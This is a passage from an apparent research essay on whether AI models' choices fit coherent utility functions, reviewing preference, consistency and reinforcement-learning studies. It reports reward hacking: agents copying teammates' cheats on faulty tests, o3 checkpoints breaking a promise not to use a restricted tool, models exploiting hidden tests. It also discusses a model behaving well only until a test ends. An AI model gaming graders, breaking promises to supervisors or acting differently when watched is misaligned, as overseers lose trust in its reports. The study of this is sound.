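Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate answers that vary with the wording from judgments that conflict under any wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. After Potash removed the effect of rewording, GLM's inconsistency fell to a level that might be zero, while Gemini's remained large. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM considerably but leave most of Gemini's inconsistency. In all seven models, rewording accounted for more than half of the variance in the gaps.

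The models' errors had no common direction, which Potash takes as a sign that they come from each model's own training rather than a shared heuristic. This is hard to be sure of, because a shared pull toward 0.5 would also make a model's direct answer higher than its other answers imply in some problems and lower in others. Suppose the plant has a 90% chance of closing if the source is careful and 10% if it is careless. With $d=0.2$, if the correct probability that the source is careful is 80%, a model would give a direct answer of 0.64, while its other answers would imply 0.59. If the correct probability is 20%, the figures would be 0.36 and 0.41.

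When the synthetic problems stated every number, all seven models solved them almost exactly, with no bias toward the middle. This is stronger evidence against the sampler. Zhu and Griffiths had told their models to reply with only a number, so the sampler may describe a model's snap judgments better than answers it has worked out.

Working out the answer doesn't remove every systematic error. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested 16 recent models on probability problems and found systematic errors when a problem was worded in an unfamiliar way or the prompt contained a wrong suggestion.

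### The Hot Mess study

Hägele and colleagues asked whether AI models mostly repeat the same mistake or make different ones. They measured this with error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to total error.

Suppose two models each get 80% of their answers right on a ten-question test, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over the questions, their errors could look like this:

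| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misses the same two questions in every run | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Misses every question in 20% of runs | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

The two models are equally accurate, but someone who runs the second model many times and takes its most common answer to each question will get nearly everything right. Doing this with the first model adds cost without improving accuracy.

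Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, real software bugs, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Error-incoherence, the share of the models' error that came from variance, rose as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This also held within single questions. When the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length, the longer half had about the same accuracy but much higher error-incoherence.

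Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

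In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues wrote that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs pursuing goals that nobody trained them to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What critics said

Many critics thought this conclusion went well beyond the experiments. One complaint is that the ratio can be high when a model hardly ever fails. For a single right-or-wrong question that a model gets right with probability $p$, it is

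$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2+p(1-p)}=p$$

so it simply equals the success rate. A model that fails once in a thousand runs has an error-incoherence of 0.999, and one that always fails has 0.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found a similar problem with the formula that Hägele and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. When a model gives a single answer in each run and its most common answer is correct, the formula counts almost all its error as variance, even if the model is rarely wrong. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the largest model had higher error-incoherence than the smallest. However, four alternative measures all fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family.

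Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that AI companies work to reduce total error, not to change its composition, and that the study is about what the remaining failures will look like. He would still prefer rare failures that vary, because copies of a model would then be less likely to pursue the same bad goal for long. This is a fair defense of the question, but it means a high ratio doesn't show that a model's behavior is generally erratic.

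Critics also pointed out that models reason longer about harder questions. The comparison within questions deals with much of this problem, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter. Longer reasoning may let a model justify more of the available answers, or a model may both ramble and guess when it gets stuck. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that extra reasoning isn't itself the cause of the scatter.

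The models in the study date from 2025. Potash's results on later models concern coherence in the ordinary sense, so they don't replicate or refute the study, but they give another reason not to blame long reasoning. When Potash compared wordings of the same question, the one that led to more reasoning produced answers that were no more or less coherent.

The most serious objection is that we may learn little about a model's goals from its errors on these tests. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably doesn't know the chemistry. That error counts as bias, but it has nothing to do with the model's goals. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show bias, because it would keep steering toward the same unwanted outcome. But this would happen only if the model acted on that goal during the test. A model that behaved well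 until the test was over might make no errors, or only the random errors a well-meaning model would make.

He also argues that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. That may be true for predicting error on similar tasks, but here a trend found on exam questions would also have to hold for the choice of goals, which the study measured little. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined target, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals.

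### A noisy maximizer

Random error can also make an agent's preferences look circular. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, but picks the option it likes less in 10% of choices, there is a 9% chance that its choices form a circle when we offer each pair once. If we offer each pair five times and take the majority choice, the chance falls below 1%. For an agent with the same error rate whose preferences really are circular, the chance rises from 73% to about 97%. Testing whether more capable models make fewer circular choices therefore requires repeating the choices, because a decline in noise could otherwise be mistaken for an improvement in the preferences themselves.

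An agent of the consistent kind most often picks the option with the highest expected utility, so a forecaster can keep the expected-utility model and add an error rate. This works well for single choices but much less well for long tasks, where uncorrected errors accumulate.

Averaging can mislead, too. If a model capably maximized one goal in half of its runs and a different goal in the other half, its average behavior would describe neither goal. Variation can also be deliberate, as it is for a perfect player of rock-paper-scissors.

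Low error-incoherence isn't evidence of maximization either. In the dry town, the gray-sky walker makes the same mistake on every gray day. So would an agent that calculated expected utilities perfectly but hated getting wet far more than the modeler assumed. Both would have error-incoherence close to zero. To tell them apart, we could change the weather or the price of umbrellas and see whether a utility function fitted to the old choices predicts the new ones.

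## Whether a utility function fitted to AI choices predicts other behavior

If an agent has a utility function, it shouldn't matter much how we measure it. Psychologists checked this on people by asking about the same bets in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Expected payoff |
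| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safer bet | 99% chance of \$4 | 1% chance of losing \$1 | \$3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of \$16 | 67% chance of losing \$2 | \$3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Both answers should depend on the same utilities, so a student should put the higher price on the bet he chose. Yet 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet.

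No money was at stake in that experiment. In another, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They answered every question three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six still priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet, and five others did so some of the time.

Random slips can't explain this. In the first experiment, the answers were distributed like this:

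| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Suppose each student has one true favorite in a pair but sometimes reports the wrong one, with independent slips in choosing and pricing. If $p$ is the probability that the true favorite is the safer bet, the four figures imply

$$p(1-p)=\frac{0.085\times 0.459-0.425\times 0.031}{(0.085+0.459)-(0.425+0.031)}\approx 0.29$$

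No probability satisfies this, because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25. At the closest possible value, $p=0.5$, the two kinds of mismatch should be equally common, but one was about 14 times as common as the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward too little, much like the anchoring that Tversky and Kahneman later described. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. With 49 other pairs of bets, the size of the prizes affected only prices, and the size of the losses affected only choices.

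These preferences are open to a money pump, and in Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview, Lichtenstein tried one on a student. He valued a long shot at 550 points and a safer bet at 400, but would rather play the safer bet. She sold him the long shot for 550, swapped it for the safer bet, and bought that back for 401, which left him 149 points poorer. He saw the problem at once, but none of the ways of removing it matched how he felt about the bets. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused.

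That student seems to have had no single ranking of the bets. Many psychologists came to think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so how the question is asked helps determine the answer. If that is also true of language models, a utility function fitted to answers to one kind of question may not predict answers to another.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

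For *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

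They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next around an average $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are one unit apart and both variances are 1, a language model should pick the better outcome 76% of the time.

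The largest models were very consistent. They ranked three outcomes in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, less than 1% of the time, while coin flips would do so a quarter of the time. Fitted utilities also predicted held-out answers better for larger models than for smaller ones.

The researchers tested gambles by treating each one as another outcome and fitting a utility to it. They compared that utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the gamble's possible results, and the gap shrank as models got larger. This is a fair test of expected utility because the sizes of the fitted utilities come from how reliably a model prefers one outcome to another, and the method doesn't force a gamble's utility to equal the average. The gap also shrank when the prompt gave no probabilities, for instance when the gamble was a Democrat winning the presidency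 in 2028 and its possible results were wins by particular candidates.

But almost all of this evidence comes from one kind of question. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time. They also found something like a preference reversal. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

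### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the two-option question but varied how good or bad each outcome was. They had an AI model write three worse and three better versions of outcomes from Mazeika's list, making a seven-step ladder for each. They discarded ladders whose order was unclear, which left 100. They then compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

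Suppose a model would rather have some outcome than a pet parrot. It should want an improved version of that outcome at least as much, so the share of wins against the parrot should never fall as we go up the ladder. These are the shares of such comparisons in which it never fell:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
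| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4 could tell which steps were better. When comparing two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the higher one about 99% of the time, with or without reasoning. The full-sized model also did worse than Mini, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows with scale.

These scores look worse than they are, because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. The ladder has six steps up, so if dips were independent and each step had the same probability $q$ of a dip, a comparison would pass with probability $(1-q)^6$. GPT-5.4's score of 41.3% would then correspond to a dip at about one step in seven, and its score of 58.6% to a dip at about one in twelve.

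Some of those dips could be noise, but Ajayi and colleagues limited it by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. A model then mostly repeats itself, and the reported win rates were usually near 0 or 1. Ordinary sampling noise should therefore be much smaller than if a model's 20 answers at each step were independent and its true win rates on neighboring steps were 50% and 55%. In that case, the higher step would get fewer wins about 32% of the time.

 

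Indifference, like noise, can produce a dip in a model with sensible preferences. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be indifferent between some neighboring steps, in which case a small change of wording could change its choice. Rerunning every ladder with reworded steps would help show which dips are real inconsistencies, since those should recur in the same places.

The measure can also inflate scores, because a model whose choices didn't depend on the ladder at all would have a flat win rate and a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its win rates were nearly flat on average, and with reasoning it had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically significant trend (58%). GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning scored only 25.3% but had a significant trend in 86% of comparisons.

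A step's position on the ladder helped predict held-out choices. Given one answer in which an AI model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, a simple fitted model ranked them correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the steps. So a fitted utility function predicts choices about new outcomes of the same kind fairly well, but is least accurate when two options are close.

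### Portfolios and penalties

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found much the same with money. Twelve models chose among investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they reliably preferred more return and less risk. But the strength of a preference changed when the researchers moved an option to another position or added a third option that was plainly worse.

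To see why this matters mostly for close choices, take a model that gives each answer a score. With two options and a temperature of 1, it picks the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}}$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the scores. Suppose that moving the first option lowers its score by 0.5. If it was ahead by 2, its probability falls from 88% to 82%, and it remains the favorite. If it was ahead by only 0.3, the probability falls from 57% to 45%, and the other option takes over.

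Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs involving the model itself. In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion or a loss of computing power, with an intensity from 0 to 10. A model that cares about both points and the penalty should switch from 3 to 2 once the penalty outweighs the extra point. In another version, picking 2 earns the model free time.

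The researchers tested eight models on six such consequences, for a total of 48 combinations. The intensity of the consequence had a statistically significant effect in 23 of them, but only five showed what the researchers considered meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

The 26 cases are weak evidence of incoherence. The prompt tells the model that its goal is to maximize points, so a model that always picks 3 may be following instructions. It may also reasonably assign a low probability to being deleted over a number game. Neither explanation accounts for the unstable shifts between options that Mikaelson and colleagues found in 45.8% of combinations.

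### Choosing a task and then doing it

In all these experiments, nothing happened to the model after it answered. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, between two Quora-style questions, or between two pieces of professional work, which the researchers cut off after 300 tokens.

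The models had clear preferences. They picked the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. That effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means that a model otherwise equally likely to pick either of two questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time.

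More capable models had fewer circular preferences. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. Part of this trend comes from weak models that often pick options by their position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 on the questions and only −0.25 on the professional tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models.

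Circular preferences are incoherent whatever causes them, so Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures. But a forecaster needs to know the cause. A tendency to pick the first option is easy to correct for by changing the order, and losing that tendency is different from acquiring more consistent preferences about tasks.

The same study also has evidence about whether preferences carry over between settings. It let the models write about any topic, then constructed questions that would elicit similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every kind that people had asked. What the models wrote freely thus predicted which questions they chose, though perhaps partly because an AI had written the new questions and the models prefer well-written prompts.

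The preference carried over less well to free time with tools. Of 400 free essays, 84% were contemplative, on subjects such as memory and attention. When the models could run programs and search the web, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, which would probably have been hard to predict from the essays alone.

### Offering models what they prefer

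*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) moved furthest from the original test. It fitted utilities to seven models' choices about saving people or animals and about political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. It then asked whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they had chosen.

Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. One version offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and another offered one from the bottom third. AI judges then compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which was which. The researchers also compared other pairs of prompts:

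| Prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The exhortation shows that the models could have written better and that the judges would have noticed. Larger differences in utility didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

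An expected-utility maximizer could still behave this way if it thought that extra effort would achieve nothing. Let $b$ be its probability that the sponsor is real, $\Delta p$ the amount by which extra effort raises its chance of winning, $\Delta U$ the value of the outcome, and $c$ the cost of the effort. The effort is worthwhile only if

$$b\,\Delta p\,\Delta U>c$$

A model that recognizes the competition as fictional has a $b$ near zero, so no outcome is worth any effort. The harmful outcomes count somewhat against this explanation, because they made the writing worse even though the sponsor was just as fictional. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and a model might respond to a harmful request without working out whether the harm would occur.

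Another possibility is that the models' strongest preference is to do what the user asks. An exhortation changes the request, but a sponsor's donation doesn't. A utility function over how well the model follows instructions might then predict its writing better than one over lives saved. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the newest frontier models. They also cite an earlier experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals. The preferences may therefore affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

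### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

A small change in instructions can also change an agent's behavior drastically. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

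When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. A utility function fitted to the agents working alone would have ranked honesty above passing the test, and it would have predicted the teams' behavior very badly.

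Perhaps the agents' utilities stayed the same and only their beliefs about payoffs changed. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to acceptance and -0.5 to breaking the rule. If it thinks cheating has a 50% chance of acceptance and honest work has a 30% chance, cheating raises its expected utility from acceptance by 0.2. That is less than the 0.5 it loses by breaking the rule, so it stays honest. After seeing the record, it may put the chances at 95% and 5%. The gain from cheating is then 0.9, which exceeds 0.5, so it cheats.

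Several of Vaid's results fit this account. Of 68 lone agents who were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. Only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this cheated. Agents who saw six honest teammates fail also cheated more often than agents with an empty record, 14% against 0%, which makes sense if they had learned that honest work fails.

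Other results are harder to explain. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, the share of agents who cheated fell only from 96% to 68%. That is well above the 44% among lone agents who knew how acceptance worked and had seen no cheating. News of a penalty should have made cheating look less worthwhile and lowered the rate further.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to cheat. The demonstration could explain why agents copied even rejected cheats. It can't be the full explanation, because showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Permission could explain why the label mattered and why the effect lasted into a second problem in the same conversation. On that second problem, 70% of agents cheated if the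 first had come with an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had come with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

We could also describe permission as a belief, such as a belief that the people in charge don't really mind. But if we choose the agent's beliefs after seeing what it did, we can fit almost any behavior, as with Edwards's adjustable weight. A better test would be to ask agents beforehand how likely each kind of submission is to be accepted and penalized, and then check whether one fixed utility function predicts what they submit.

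Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so we shouldn't assume that a model's honesty in one setup will carry over to another.

### From fitted utilities to mechanisms

These experiments could hardly have refuted Claim 1, that some utility function fits an agent's behavior, because even the cheating agents satisfy it if we describe the outcomes finely enough. The low rate of preference cycles in *Utility Engineering* is a stronger result, because the paper fixed the list of outcomes in advance and a model could have failed the test.

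How well a simple utility function over outcomes predicts behavior in new cases (Claim 2) depends on how new the cases are. It predicts held-out choices between two options well, but does less well on close comparisons or open questions. It fails most clearly in Zhou and Ackerman's competition, at least when the utilities are fitted without measuring what the models believed. Vaid didn't fit a utility function, but his results show how much a forecaster would miss by testing agents only in isolation.

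Claim 3, that the agent internally computes expected utilities, needs evidence about mechanisms. Two of the studies looked for utilities inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a language model's internal activity. For larger language models, these predictions explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So a model's internal activity contains information about what it will choose, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information to choose, or whether it multiplies utilities by probabilities.

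Buchanan and Foster read utilities directly from the scores that open models give to possible answers. They prove that choosing an answer from these scores is equivalent to maximizing a utility with random noise added. The equivalence holds for every token a language model produces, including "Paris" after "The capital of France is", so it can't show that the model weighs outcomes. They therefore treat stable preferences as something to test separately.

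A better test of claim 3 would change a model's internal representation of how good or how probable an outcome is, and observe how its choices change. If the model computes expected utilities, making an outcome seem twice as good should have the same effect on whether the model chooses a gamble as making it seem twice as likely, provided the gamble's other outcome has a utility of zero.

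## What pushes an agent toward coherent choice

The utilities that researchers fit to an AI model's choices often fail to carry over to a new setting. That could change if something corrects the model's inconsistencies. Katja Grace suggests that the agent might fix them itself, the people or processes that produce the agent might remove them, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. She doesn't know how strong any of these pressures is. For people, some of the best evidence about such pressures comes from markets.

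### Traders at a card show

People often want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Prospect theory explains this pattern, called the endowment effect, by counting giving something up as a loss. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List tested for the effect at a sports-card show. He gave each of 148 people one of two pieces of memorabilia of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have received the one they liked less and swapped it.

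| Group | People | Share who swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dealers | 74 | 45% |
| Other visitors, at least six trades a month | 30 | 47% |
| Other visitors, fewer trades | 44 | 7% |

People without an endowment effect may simply be more likely to take up trading. To check this, List later induced randomly chosen people to trade more, and they became more willing to swap. In another experiment, published in 2004, experienced traders showed little or no endowment effect for mugs and candy bars, which they didn't normally trade. So what people learn from trading seems to carry over to other goods, at least when the task is still a swap.

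It is less clear what the traders had learned. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard found in 2010 that the effect disappeared in people they had forced to trade in earlier rounds, but not in people who had been free to keep what they had. Inexperienced people may be wary of trading itself, in which case experience removes that wariness without changing their tastes.

List's experiments also don't test exploitation, since a visitor who refuses a good swap misses a gain but loses no money. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) tested the money-pump argument more closely by repeatedly trading against people whose prices for bets contradicted their choices. The contradictions nearly disappeared after a few rounds. In 2003 Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that the effect carried over to a second set of bets on which nobody was exploiting the subjects. People became consistent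 mostly by lowering their prices for the long shots, while keeping the same choices between bets.

In all these cases people made the same kind of decision many times, and those who lost money saw the loss soon afterward. But someone who makes the Allais choices sees the result of only one gamble, and no result would show him that his two choices were inconsistent.

### What next-word prediction leaves behind

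An AI model gets far more feedback than any card dealer, but only on the tasks its developers train it on. Gigerenzer treats a heuristic as fitted to the world in which it is used. If we treat a model as fitted to its training in the same way, we should expect it to perform well on what training rewarded and make odd mistakes elsewhere.

R. Thomas McCoy and four colleagues, including the Thomas Griffiths of the resource-rationality work, made this argument about language models in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so they expected errors on tasks where the right answer is an improbable piece of text. By Bayes' rule,

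$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

For a task like decoding a cipher, how common the output is in written text shouldn't matter, because only one output fits the input, but it will matter to a model that decodes imperfectly. Suppose the letters favor the right sentence over a more ordinary one by 50 to 1, and the ordinary sentence is 200 times as common in written text. The model should then favor the wrong sentence by 4 to 1.

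GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. It was also better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. For example, it multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, much more reliably than it multiplied by 7/5 and added 31.

This approach applies rational analysis to a machine, and it predicted the errors before anyone had looked for them. The predictions have since become less useful. In 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. It did far better on the rare tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. A current agent can write a short program to decode the cipher, and then the probability of the sentence no longer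 matters. McCoy's argument still applies to whatever the agent does without checking, and it fits the later finding that models make systematic errors on probability problems with unfamiliar wording.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Developers can also design training to reward coherent reasoning. Samuel Müller and colleagues did this in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) by training networks on artificial data sets drawn from a chosen prior. To predict held-out points as well as possible on average across such data sets, a network must give the Bayesian answer.

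The bookbags show why. Suppose we train a network to predict the next chip, using many sequences from bags chosen by a fair coin. After 8 red chips and 4 blue, the bag is the mostly red one with probability 0.97, so the best prediction is

$$0.97\times 0.7+0.03\times 0.3\approx 0.69$$

If nine bags in ten were mostly blue during training, the best prediction after the same 12 chips is only 0.61. A network trained that way will keep predicting 0.61, the correct Bayesian answer for its training proportions, even when a coin flip chooses the bag, unless it receives information that the proportions have changed.

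Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried something similar with language models in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Each model recommended flights to a user over five rounds and learned after each round which flight the user wanted. Without extra training, the models improved little after the first round. The researchers trained some copies on the guesses of a Bayesian program and others on the correct answers. The copies trained on the program's guesses did better, even though many of its early guesses were wrong. This makes sense because the correct answer can't be worked out from the evidence available in the first round, whereas the program's guess reflects what that evidence supports. The training also helped with hotels and online shopping, which it hadn't included.

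These results show that training can make a model's judgments more Bayesian, and that some of the improvement transfers. They support modeling the trained system as if it used Bayes' rule, but they don't establish whether it multiplies priors by likelihoods internally.

### What reinforcement learning selects

Training by reinforcement learning can also spread behavior that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads under selection. In its simplest form,

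$$\Delta \bar{s}=\frac{\text{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $s$ records whether an attempt shows the trait and $w$ is how strongly training favors the attempt. Suppose 20% of a model's answers include a confident opening line. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.6, and the others earn 0.5. If each kind of answer grows in proportion to its reward, the covariance is 0.016 and the average reward is 0.52, so the confident line spreads from 20% to about 23% of answers in one step. It spreads even if it does nothing to earn the reward and merely tends to come with good answers. A trait that no answer shows can't spread at all, however useful it would be.

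Training will favor coherence where inconsistent answers score worse. Ge and colleagues found that open models trained for mathematical reasoning came closer to maximizing expected payoff than counterparts without that training, presumably for this reason.

But rewarding something doesn't guarantee that the model will maximize it. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, measured how far models fell short of the best achievable score on the values they were trained toward. Training reduced the shortfall without removing it. Combining several answers to the same question helped, as did longer reasoning, though with diminishing returns. For mathematics and programming, however, they defined a rational answer as a correct one, so the shortfall is the error rate, and a model that can't solve a hard problem counts as irrational.

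Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, analyzes the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. Suppose developers have enough computation for 10,000 practice attempts. If they divide the attempts evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in 1,000 of them. With 1,000 kinds of task, that trick can be reinforced in only ten attempts, while a strategy that helps with every kind can still be reinforced in all 10,000.

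One such strategy is to work out what the grader (the process that scores the model's answers) will reward, and then do that. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that sufficiently diverse training can make the habit dominant even if the model hardly ever reasons this way at first. The result depends on the assumption that thinking about reward scores higher than ordinary skill and transfers at least as well. The same result applies to other strategies that help with many tasks, such as arithmetic and trying to do what the user wants.

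### Does the model care what the grader thinks?

A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its user behave the same way as long as the grader rewards help. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They had an AI write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
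2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style of code may infer that users like it too. They applied the method to checkpoints, meaning versions saved partway through training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke its promise:

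| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The rule "do what the grader rewards" thus correctly predicts about 58% of the early checkpoint's choices and 89% of the late one's. This is some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model toward satisfying claim 2, that a simple utility function predicts its behavior in new cases. However, the late checkpoint's apparent goal isn't the one its developers wanted. Most of the earlier tests of fitted utilities didn't measure beliefs, but in this one, changing the model's beliefs changed its behavior.

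The o3 checkpoints also sided increasingly with the grader on trivial matters of coding style, while their preferences between the other authorities changed little. But the trend varied by task, and all the tasks resembled the coding work on which developers use reinforcement learning heavily. The checkpoints also hadn't had the safety training that OpenAI gives a released model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but we can't assume that reinforcement learning always does.

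Seeking reward is also different from cheating to get it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat in a video game that learned to spin in circles collecting points. The boat exploited its reward without having any concept of reward. A model that does seek reward might decide not to cheat on a programming test because it expects the grader to catch it.

Models also differ in how often they cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by the evaluation group METR, which detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Some of the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. Frequent cheating doesn't make a model incoherent, since a model that cheats at every opportunity may be pursuing a high score very consistently.

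### A shopkeeper that customers could talk into anything

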